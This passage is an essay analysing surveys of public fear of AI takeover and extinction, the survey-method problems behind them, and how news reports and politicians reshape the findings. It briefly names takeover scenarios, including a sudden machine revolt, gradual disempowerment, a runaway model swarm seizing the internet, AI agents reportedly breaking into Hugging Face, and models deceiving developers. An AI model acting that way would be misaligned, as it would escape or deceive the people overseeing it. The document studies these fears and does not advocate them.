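The 20% is better read as an upper limit on the share who had a sudden takeover in mind than as an estimate of it. YouGov's theme covers AI that escapes human control, but also shifts in who holds power, AI weapons, and large-scale harm to society in general, so someone who talked only about weapons would count. YouGov illustrates the theme with a man's prediction that AI may have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. He may have been afraid of extinction, but the quotation doesn't mention that or machines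 being in control.

YouGov also put some fears about control under other themes. One woman quoted under governance expected AI to start writing its own code, and said she didn't want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman determining how my government should act". Another theme covers humans keeping the final say in medicine, education and war. Someone worried about slowly handing decisions to machines could be counted there instead of in the 20%.

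About 237 people (20% of 1,184) raised existential risk, and YouGov counted 1,383 mentions, so they each mentioned it nearly six times on average, though the interviewer's follow-up questions may have kept some of them on the subject. They were also more negative about it than people were about any other theme. More people brought up jobs, but YouGov found that they had little to add beyond saying they were concerned.

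The opening question probably affected what people said. A person speaking to the head of a company may ask for changes the company could make next month, such as better privacy settings, and not mention fears about the end of the world. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about risks more directly and surveyed a much bigger sample, 5,023 US adults, in June 2025. It asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and their most common concern was AI weakening human skills and connections. This is close to what worried the 62% in the ABC poll, and neither concern requires machines to revolt.

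There is less evidence from outside the United States. YouGov's British respondents were most negative about AI's effect on creative work, while Americans were most negative about existential risk. Britons watch many of the same films and use many of the same AI products, so neither the films nor the products can fully explain what people are most negative about.

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented a representative sample of the British public with four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. Each hope had a matching fear. For example, AI might free people from work or make them obsolete, and it might give them power over their enemies or turn that power against them in an uprising. The other two fears were that people would lose their humanity or lose interest in each other. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea of AI becoming more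 powerful than humans. Only two of the eight stories, an easier life and a longer one, left people more excited than concerned. About a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The results are dated, since the survey took place years before ChatGPT, but they show that people already had fears about AI other than an uprising.

### Sixteen worries on one list

Asking people to rate many worries on the same scale makes it possible to compare them. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how the website Clearer Thinking did this in October 2025 with 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform. They rated 16 worries from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), in random order. Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second. Five of the others correspond roughly to the events that people call an AI takeover:

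| Event | Worry on the list | Rank out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted seizure of power | AI used for authoritarian control | 3 |
| Automation of jobs | AI elimination of jobs | 4 |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Concentration of power caused by AI | 5 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Ceding of more and more control to AIs | 7 |
| Sudden takeover | Superintelligence | 13 |

People were clearly more worried about authoritarian control than about ceding control or superintelligence. The order of those two is much less certain, because the averages in the middle of the list were so close that a new sample could easily have reversed some of them. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth but still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other worry except the suffering of AI systems themselves.

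The match in the table isn't perfect either. Half of the participants read a longer description of each worry, and the one for superintelligence included both AI that nobody can control and a single person who controls the entire world through AI. Some of those who gave it a 4 may have been thinking of the person.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a different order when it asked Americans to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The reasons with the most support concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). A campaign group's own poll deserves some caution, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Clearer Thinking asked about AI in general, which includes existing harms such as voice-cloning scams, while the institute asked about systems that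 don't exist yet, where it makes sense to think about the largest possible harms.

Clearer Thinking also found that people who were more concerned about one AI risk were usually more concerned about the others, including risks as different as plagiarism and killer drones. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Travis M. infers that people have an overall level of concern about AI. If so, a high score for superintelligence partly reflects how a person feels about AI as a whole, and we can't tell from it how much thought they have given to superintelligence.

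Differences in how people use rating scales could also explain at least some of this. One person's "moderately" may be another's "extremely". All 16 items were worries, so someone who tends to pick high numbers would score high on all of them, and the items would seem connected even if his actual fears had little to do with each other. Including some hopes would have helped to separate the two explanations, because someone who is anxious about AI should rate the hopes low, while someone who just tends to pick high numbers should rate them high too.

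### Never smarter than us, but out of control

Yahoo and YouGov did mix hopes and fears, and the result looks strange. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults in late October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* gives the share who thought each of five statements somewhat or very likely:

- AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence: 61%
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can: 64%
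- AI will be advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change: 60%
- AI will become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it": 63%
- AI will destroy humanity: 53%

Majorities seem to expect both that AI will never be smarter than us and that it will be too smart for us to control. But these could be different majorities. To find the smallest possible overlap, start with the 39% who didn't call it likely that AI would never surpass us. Even if all of them were among the 63% who expected to lose control, another 24% must have come from people who gave both answers. In general, for any two answers *A* and *B* from the same group of people:

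P(*A* and *B*) ≥ P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1

Here the minimum overlap is 0.61 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.24, so the true overlap could be anything from 24% to 61%. If both figures were too high by the poll's margin of error of 3.1 points, the minimum would fall to about 18%. This assumes that the same people answered both items. Yahoo/YouGov put some other questions to random halves of the sample, and if it had done so with these two, there would be no overlap to calculate.

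If at least a quarter of Americans did give both answers, they did not necessarily contradict themselves. "Somewhat likely" is a loose phrase, and someone who uses it for anything above 30% can apply it to two events that exclude each other, just as a football fan can think a win for each team is somewhat likely.

Even if "likely" means more than 50%, the two statements can both be true. Software doesn't have to be cleverer than people to get out of their control, as computer viruses have shown for decades. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes needs AI systems that are about as capable as a person, as long as there are enough of them. (The phrase "so intellectually advanced" sits awkwardly with this, since it suggests that intelligence is what makes AI uncontrollable.)

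People may also mean different things by "human intelligence". In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 44% said that AI was better than humans at answering factual questions and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, while for creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Someone who sees creativity as the core of intelligence could believe that AI will never surpass human intelligence and still expect it to outwit the people who run the power grid.

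To be consistent, however, a respondent may have to accept a combination she finds unlikely. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AI never surpasses human intelligence and a 55% chance that it becomes uncontrollable. By the same formula, she must give at least a 15% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable without ever surpassing human intelligence. If she finds that combination absurd, she has to lower one of her first two numbers. The poll can't show how many respondents would have accepted the 15% and how many would have changed their answers.

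Some respondents also distinguished an AI takeover from extinction. Since 63% expected AI to become uncontrollable and 53% expected it to destroy humanity, at least 10% called loss of control likely without calling destruction likely.

### How wording shapes the answer

Another possible explanation for the Yahoo/YouGov results is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement, or to call it likely, whatever its content. All five statements got between 53% and 64%, though some are hopeful and others dreadful. We'd expect such similar results if a fair number of people were responding this way.

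To detect whether people agree with a statement regardless of what it says, researchers usually reverse it for half of the sample. If 61% of one half agree that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence, and 60% of the other half agree that it probably will, the two shares add up to 121%. Only one of the statements can be true, so many people must have agreed with whichever one they got.

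University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults in which majorities agreed with both favorable and unfavorable statements about AI. Of those surveyed, 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. These expectations are compatible, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome. About two thirds thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4% thought it would cross boundaries that it shouldn't. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement in a survey, doesn't fully explain the answers.

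The order of the questions can matter as much as their wording. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. About 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when they had already answered whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union, presumably because they then saw it as a matter of fairness.

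Yahoo/YouGov's respondents answered at least thirty questions on other subjects before they got to AI, including the government shutdown, a possible recession and the price of groceries. In one of them, 60% said they felt more anxious about their finances than a year earlier. Thinking about these problems might have made them more pessimistic about AI, or it might have made AI seem less important by comparison. Finding out which would require a comparison with people who got the AI questions first. Clearer Thinking's random order is a partial remedy, because it keeps any one worry from always being inflated by the one before it.

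People also give *pseudo-opinions*, answers they make up on the spot about something they have never considered. George Bishop and colleagues showed this around 1980 by asking people in Cincinnati about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion on it.

Many people may have thought just as little about AI takeover, though it isn't fictitious in that sense. In an August poll by YouGov (2025), 40% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". The same month, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reported that only 5% of respondents said they were unfamiliar with the topic of "AI dominating humans" when given that option. People can worry about AI without understanding it, so the other 95% weren't all making up their answers. Still, the gap between 40% and 5% is large enough to suggest that some were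 reacting to the word "dominating".

One way to find out what people have in mind is to ask about the same idea in different words. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults, partly to repeat and extend an earlier YouGov poll in this way. It asked how worried people were about AI's negative effects, how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and 50 years, and which threats to humanity's existence seemed most likely. If people rank AI high in one format and low in another, they probably had no settled view before the poll.

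Wording doesn't always matter, though. For a Yahoo/YouGov survey question about the demolition of the White House's East Wing, half of the respondents read a plain description, and the other half also read President Trump's promise that the new wing would be more beautiful than ever. Approval was 26% in both groups, presumably because most people already had a firm opinion of Trump.

Clearer Thinking got a similar result for AI. Half of its participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples, such as a billion superintelligent AI systems working together. The longer version raised concern by 0.14 points on the 0-to-4 scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views about AI, or may have been so concerned that there was little room for more. The result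 counts against the idea that pollsters can create fear with a few vivid details. But a third possibility is that people rate their general feeling about AI whenever they see the word, regardless of the details. This would also explain why ratings of the 16 worries were so closely correlated.

### Concern, rank and probability

The format of a question can change the result far more than a few extra sentences. These polls all asked American adults whether AI, or in one case any technology, might end humanity:

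| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
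| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the (up to three) likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |

Some of the differences may be due to opinions changing over time, since Americans heard a great deal about AI in the summer of 2026. But opinions are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the gap between the 16% and the 53%, because YouGov collected both figures within about ten weeks.

The 41% comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. It should be higher than any figure for AI alone, because anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. One reason it's lower is that YouGov asked about something that *will* happen, while Quinnipiac asked about something that *could potentially* threaten survival, which is easier to agree with. People may also not think of AI when they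 read "a technology" unless someone mentions it.

The choice of answers also affects the results. Verasight found that 69% of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans (28% somewhat, 20% very and 21% extremely), but its survey offered three levels of concern and only one of unconcern. Someone who thought the idea a bit far-fetched but not impossible had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned", and "somewhat" was probably closer. Quinnipiac's scale had two levels on each side, so its 73% doesn't have this problem. If we count only those who chose "very" or "extremely", Verasight's figure drops to 41% and Quinnipiac's to 38%, not far from the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. So perhaps a third or more of Americans take the possibility very seriously, and another third say they are concerned when asked.

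Headlines often omit such differences. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which most respondents accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but a person can accept that without being terrified.

None of these questions measures how probable people think extinction is. Concern depends on the size of a loss as well as its chance, which is why people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction could reasonably say they were very concerned, because a 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths means 30 million expected deaths. So the 73% who are concerned may agree with the forecasters, but the 53% who think AI will probably destroy humanity put the chance far higher.

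Ranking questions force people to compare risks, which makes it harder to be equally worried about everything. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, nuclear war came first as a likely cause of human extinction, with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%, while "robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%. People could choose only three causes, so a low rank doesn't mean they have little fear of AI. Fewer Democrats than Republicans chose AI (12% compared with 18%), but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. When ABC's pollsters asked about each risk by itself in October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI.

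Opinions may also have changed between the two surveys. Clearer Thinking found no link between people's politics and their overall concern in October 2025. Eleven months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. Because the surveys didn't ask the same question, it's hard to say how much of the party gap is new.

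Asking people for the percentage chance of a specific outcome by a given date, such as AI causing human extinction by 2050, would avoid some of these problems. We could compare their answers with forecasters', and someone who said 5% for extinction and 60% for the loss of most jobs would tell us a lot about what they fear. But many people say 50% when they mean they have no idea, and few are used to distinguishing 1% from 0.1%.

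People's answers also depend on what they are told to assume. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that half of Americans see serious harm to humanity as very likely if companies build advanced AI without proper safeguards. Someone who expects excellent safeguards can agree with that without being worried. To learn what people actually expect, we'd also need to know how likely they think it is that developers will leave the safeguards out.

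### Fear without a scenario

People who can't say what they are afraid of may still have good reason to be afraid. If you sign a contract drafted by a much better lawyer who works for the other side, you may expect to get a bad deal without knowing which clause will hurt you. If you could find the clause, you'd be less worried, because you could strike it out. Most people are in a similar position with AI. They know that others understand it better, and three quarters of them don't trust the people in charge of it.

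The comparison with the other side's lawyer best supports the fear that most people put first, that humans will use AI against other humans. We know that the lawyer has different interests from ours, and we have seen companies and governments use an advantage against people who lacked it. The comparison gives less support to the fear of a sudden takeover, because LeCun and Russell disagree about whether an AI would have interests of its own.

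A vague fear can also be the sum of several definite ones. Suppose someone believes AI could take control from humanity in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This person can be seriously worried about a takeover while thinking that each particular scenario is probably false, and can honestly answer "I don't know" if a pollster asks which one they have in mind. But the 23% figure depends on the scenarios being independent. If all five require AI systems that seek power and are good at hiding it, they will tend to happen or fail together, and the total could be close to 5%.

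Some people would tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI dominating humans but couldn't explain how it would happen. They may have several possible futures in mind and not know which will come, or they may just have a bad feeling about AI or the times in general. Polls can't distinguish these two groups, but the test of sorting imagined histories might. Researchers could give real respondents half a page on each of four histories: a coup with loyal drones, a comfortable life without influence, a machine revolt, and a future that is just as bleak but in which AI plays no part. People with several definite fears should recognise some of these and reject others. Someone who picks the bleak future without AI as readily as the rest is probably worried about something other than AI.

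## How do takeover stories spread through film, news and politics?

Most people learn about the idea of an AI takeover from a film, a headline or a speech rather than from Bostrom's book or Kulveit's paper. Films, headlines and speeches don't have room for the whole argument, and the people who shorten it tend to cut the details that tell the audience which event to fear. They drop conditions, add verbs that imply intention, turn a probability into a prediction, and merge separate causes.

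### Small changes of wording

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". By "full" he meant machines that could match people and then redesign themselves ever faster, and in the same interview he called the simpler AI of the day very useful. The BBC headed its report "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind". Dropping "full" turned a warning about a machine that nobody had built into a warning about AI in general, including existing software such as spam filters. Writers who stop quoting Good before "docile enough" also drop a condition, but their omission makes the claim sound safer.

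A change of verb can matter as much as a missing condition. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over hats, balls and books. They reported that adjusting both programs at once "led to divergence from human language". The programs earned points for good deals but not for good English, so their messages became repetitive gibberish. The researchers solved this by keeping one program fixed. Facebook described the result more dramatically in its own blog post, writing that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Some weeks later the technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Divergence can happen by accident, but developing a language sounds deliberate, and the word "panic" suggests that the engineers had discovered the bots doing it.

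Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, suggest that journalists add some of this humanising language themselves but take much of it from research papers and company press releases, as BGR could have done here. Most of it is harmless. More than a fifth of the 190 humanising sentences they found from the six months before ChatGPT's launch were versions of one cliché, about how "AI thinks" a celebrity will look at 50, 60 and 70.

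Such verbs do more harm when they hide a person's role. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that people debating AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the humans behind the harm. For example, "The AI denied him parole" leaves out the board that bought the program and follows its advice, and the prisoner's lawyer would need to know about that board.

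### What happened to one poll

The firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. AI was in the news that week, because a researcher had left Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called for the industry to slow down. Public First asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a report by a Russian news agency, gives the full spread of answers:

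- almost certain: 17%
- a significant risk: 20%
- a moderate risk: 26%
- a very small risk: 15%
- no risk: 7%
- no answer: 15%

Politico added up the top three answers and reported that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The sum is correct, but 48% saw a moderate risk *at most*, and only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". Either side has the larger share if the 26% who chose "moderate" are counted with it. "Moderate" is also as vague as Yahoo/YouGov's "somewhat likely", and could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

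The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept close to these answers but rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds". Other outlets changed more. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as feeling fear, and changed "almost certain" to "certain". Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half believed "AI platforms could wipe out humanity", which sounds like the products people already use rather than the advanced AI in the question. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* kept the "moderate risk" but took the result as a reminder of how deeply people dislike AI, with emotions "ranging from hate to fear".

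Two days after the poll came out, the headline of Landymore's article for the website Futurism described the majority as "terrified". The article itself reports the "moderate" answers correctly and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The published figures don't measure terror, and some are evidence against it. Public First also asked whether developers should pause, and 48% said yes. Since 63% saw a moderate risk or worse, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause, which would be surprising if they were terrified.

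The headline about a different poll made voters sound indifferent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and didn't list AI. The headline weakened "likely" to "could" and treated leaving AI out of the top two issues as not caring. A voter with a sick child and an unpaid mortgage may care a good deal about extinction and still list health care and the cost of living. The figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and listed AI, so most of those who listed AI were probably worried about something else. Americans didn't go from indifference to terror over the summer, because the writers of both headlines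 chose emotions that the polls hadn't measured.

Interfax's subheading shows how a probability can turn into a prediction. Under a headline that Americans think AI *may* destroy humanity, it adds that more than half of them are sure of this. Strictly, one can be sure that something may happen, but a hurried reader will conclude that half of Americans are sure it will. Another error makes the result less frightening. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 called the risk moderate. In fact, 70% called it *at least* moderate, which includes those who rated it higher.

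Public First's question didn't specify a mechanism, and Quinnipiac's poll later that month suggests that many respondents would have been thinking of human misuse rather than a machine revolt. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian newspaper article named after the poll's sponsor, added mechanisms. It said that the risk went beyond a deliberate attack by AI, and that the more immediate danger was handing decisions to systems people can't control. It cited self-improving models and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as grounds for alarm. This made the poll's single percentage seem to cover a revolt, a loss of control and a hacking incident, though respondents hadn't been asked about any of them.

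The same article reports a much more specific fear. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of runaway models could seize the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That damage would fall far short of human extinction, so his worry can't explain why anyone would think extinction almost certain.

### Film and pictures

When a takeover story leaves out the mechanism, most readers can fill it in from films they have seen. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, by Cave, Craig and colleagues. They found that popular stories in the English-speaking West usually give AI a humanlike body and swing between exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears, and they warned that false fears could misdirect public debate. The report is dated,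 because it was written before chatbots brought AI into everyday use, but the older stories still circulate, as when Theusch mentioned *Terminator*.

A sudden revolt makes a better film than gradual disempowerment because it has a villain, a date and a battle. Gradual disempowerment would happen through many sensible decisions, such as purchasing managers signing contracts, and nobody could say afterwards which one was the mistake. If films are people's main source, we'd expect them to picture a sudden takeover even if a gradual one were more likely.

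News editors also struggle to illustrate AI, because a program that ranks job applicants doesn't look like anything. Dihal and Duarte's guide *Better Images of AI* (2023) lists what they commonly use instead: humanlike robots, glowing brains, streams of code, and a robot's finger meeting a human one as in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. A picture of a robot above an article about biased hiring suggests the wrong cause. Only experiments on readers could show whether such pictures make them fear the wrong thing.

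### What the news covers

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies, on the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His later counts suggest that if the public has a Hollywood view of AI, that view can't have come from most news coverage.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) identified 16,312 English-language articles describing some harm from AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these, or about 1,180 articles. Economic harms, including job loss, appeared in 25.3%, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. These articles covered Theusch's worry about his job far more often than his worry about killer robots.

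The 7.24% figure is rough. Allaham and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4o to label the harms, and when they checked it on 1,060 hand-labelled summaries, it had put 14.6% into a plainly wrong category. The "existential risks" category is so small that a few misplaced articles can affect its percentage. It includes extinction, AI that acts against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons. Grouping these together makes counting easier but merges different causes, as Kommersant did.

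US news outlets emphasize different AI dangers depending on their politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared these outlets as part of a study of 31,252 articles from six countries. Right-leaning outlets gave most attention to misuse by malicious actors, and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental harm. Outlets on the right also mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). A conservative and a liberal who both tell a pollster that the media convinced them AI is dangerous could therefore be thinking of different dangers, such as misuse by terrorists and harm by employers.

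To study wording more closely, Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. Two people independently coded 200 sentences about danger from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase concerned specific harms such as fraud, but the share of sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one coder and from 16% to 30.5% for the other.

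Since total coverage had grown too, the number of vague warnings must have risen more than tenfold. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, can't account for this, because the share of articles that mentioned it stayed at about 1.9%. Many more writers seem to have been calling AI dangerous without explaining how. Humanising language fell from 3.22% of sentences to 2.33%, but with so many more articles, people probably came across more of it than before.

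Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies in which Brause and colleagues found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in news coverage of AI. More recent work describes a more sober tone. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil hyped AI less between 2020 and 2023 than critics had assumed, but often treated its advance as inevitable. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies were cautious and wrote more about current uses than about speculative futures. Their coverage was more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

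These findings are consistent if most articles about AI cover business or new products and a small but growing minority cover disaster. They make it hard to blame "the media" as a whole for the fear of takeover. A few articles could still have caused most of that fear, but a content analysis wouldn't show this because it gives an article nobody opened the same weight as one that millions shared. The two large counts by Allaham and colleagues also include no articles after October 2024, so they miss the warnings and incidents of 2026.

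### Why a speaker may leave out the route

Some claims are vague before anyone retells them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by experts and public figures, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

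The sentence includes no explanation of how AI would cause extinction, so people who feared different threats could all sign it. A biologist worried about engineered diseases could sign alongside a computer scientist worried about a superintelligent system.

The signatories didn't all agree even on "extinction", the one definite word in the sentence they signed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and was then surprised by the headlines. He explained on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the sentence to put AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger to take seriously without panicking. The signatures are good evidence that many informed people were worried, but we can't count them as votes for any particular scenario.

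A sentence like this is also easy to repeat. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The warning had no conditions attached, so she could repeat it without leaving any out.

This kind of agreement can be enough to justify general caution, but somebody eventually has to choose a remedy, and people will then disagree again.

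American politicians were close to that point in September 2026. Common Dreams reports on a forum that brought together Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist who once worked as Trump's chief strategist. They can oppose the same companies without agreeing on what the threat is. Earlier that month, according to Blaze Media, Sanders had proposed a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence. The ban would address the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it wouldn't help Theusch, since a truck can drive itself without being superintelligent. Senator Chris Van Hollen, whom Common Dreams also quotes, wanted rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, to stop AI "from doing grave harm". Testing might reveal a model that deceives its developers, but not gradual disempowerment.

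A politician may have honest reasons for leaving the harm unnamed. He may not know which danger is the most serious, or he may think several call for the same first step. But voters who hear only "grave harm" can't tell whether he has thought about it.

### Do AI companies gain from talk of doom?

Companies may have their own reasons for keeping the danger large and vague. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who sell AI both believe the technology is immensely powerful. In their view, a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising it, and people worried about extinction pay less attention to biased software and badly paid workers. The Express Tribune reports that in Politico's poll, 26% thought the AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed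 them.

These two answers are compatible, because a person can believe a warning and also hope to profit from it. Bender and Hanna's argument is a good reason to discount a chief executive's claims about the power of his own product. But it gives no reason to discount evidence that outsiders can check, or warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as the researcher who had just left Anthropic.

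The charge also fits some kinds of takeover better than others. The claim that a company's model could outwit humanity might impress an investor, but a warning that its chief executive could use the model to seize the country would be poor advertising. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar nevertheless count a coup from inside an AI company among the serious possibilities. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't flatter any company either, because it requires only many adequate machines that cost less than people, not a brilliant one.

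Another reply is that some of the warnings have cost the companies behind them money. Kommersant reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of questions about safety. If that was his real reason, the company gave up a great deal, which makes it less likely that its warnings are only advertising. The industry's calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence. Kommersant adds that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together could look like collusion and break American antitrust law, which exists because agreements among competitors often benefit those competitors. A joint slowdown could spare each company an expensive race, so a company might support one for safety, profit or both.

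### Dismissals can be vague too

People who reject talk of takeover are often just as vague. Freethink's article says the public gets "the science-fiction version of the AI story", and the Reuters Institute's piece mentions "wild claims about possible future existential risk". Readers can't tell from either phrase which claims the writer thinks are false.

People who call an AI takeover "science fiction" may mean that it has appeared in a novel, that the technology doesn't exist yet, that it never could exist, or that the real danger would look different from the one in films. The first is not an objection, since submarines and moon landings appeared in novels too. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the last point, because their account has no robot army. Only the claim that the technology could never exist would rule out a takeover, and that claim would need an argument.

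"Hype" is equally ambiguous. If it means that AI can do less than its makers promise, that counts against Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of capable AI copies, but gives us more reason to worry about hospitals and courts relying on faulty software, such as the program that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. If "hype" means only that companies profit from the claim, the claim may still be true.

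Cumhuriyet reports that President Trump dismissed talk of AI getting out of control, saying a sick plot lay behind it. Someone who agrees with him could believe that AI can't get out of control, that it could but won't, or that it might and his opponents are exaggerating the danger for their own ends. Trump also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. That claim is much clearer, and people can look for evidence about it. But it doesn't rebut any of the warnings about AI, because it could be true even if they were all correct.

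## Does talk of takeover change what people believe and want done?

People object to loose talk of an AI takeover because they expect it to affect whoever hears it, but they disagree about how.

Some people expect talk of takeover to distract from the risks AI poses today. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial was headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Bender and Hanna made the same complaint in *Scientific American*. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, may draw people away from more pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

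Research on health campaigns might lead others to expect fatalism. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte argued that a frightening warning makes people protect themselves only if they believe they can. If they don't, they manage their fear by avoiding the subject or giving up. In the Los Angeles Times report, Theusch sounded close to giving up when he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

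Kestin and Soares (2026) conclude more hopefully, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, that people who hear the arguments in person can come to treat AI risk as a higher priority. Travis M. of Clearer Thinking suggests that people may already have stable views about AI, in which case one more warning would change little.

More than one of these predictions could be right, because the same warning could lead a senator to write a bill and leave a truck driver feeling helpless.

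### Do warnings of extinction push out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Three groups each read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

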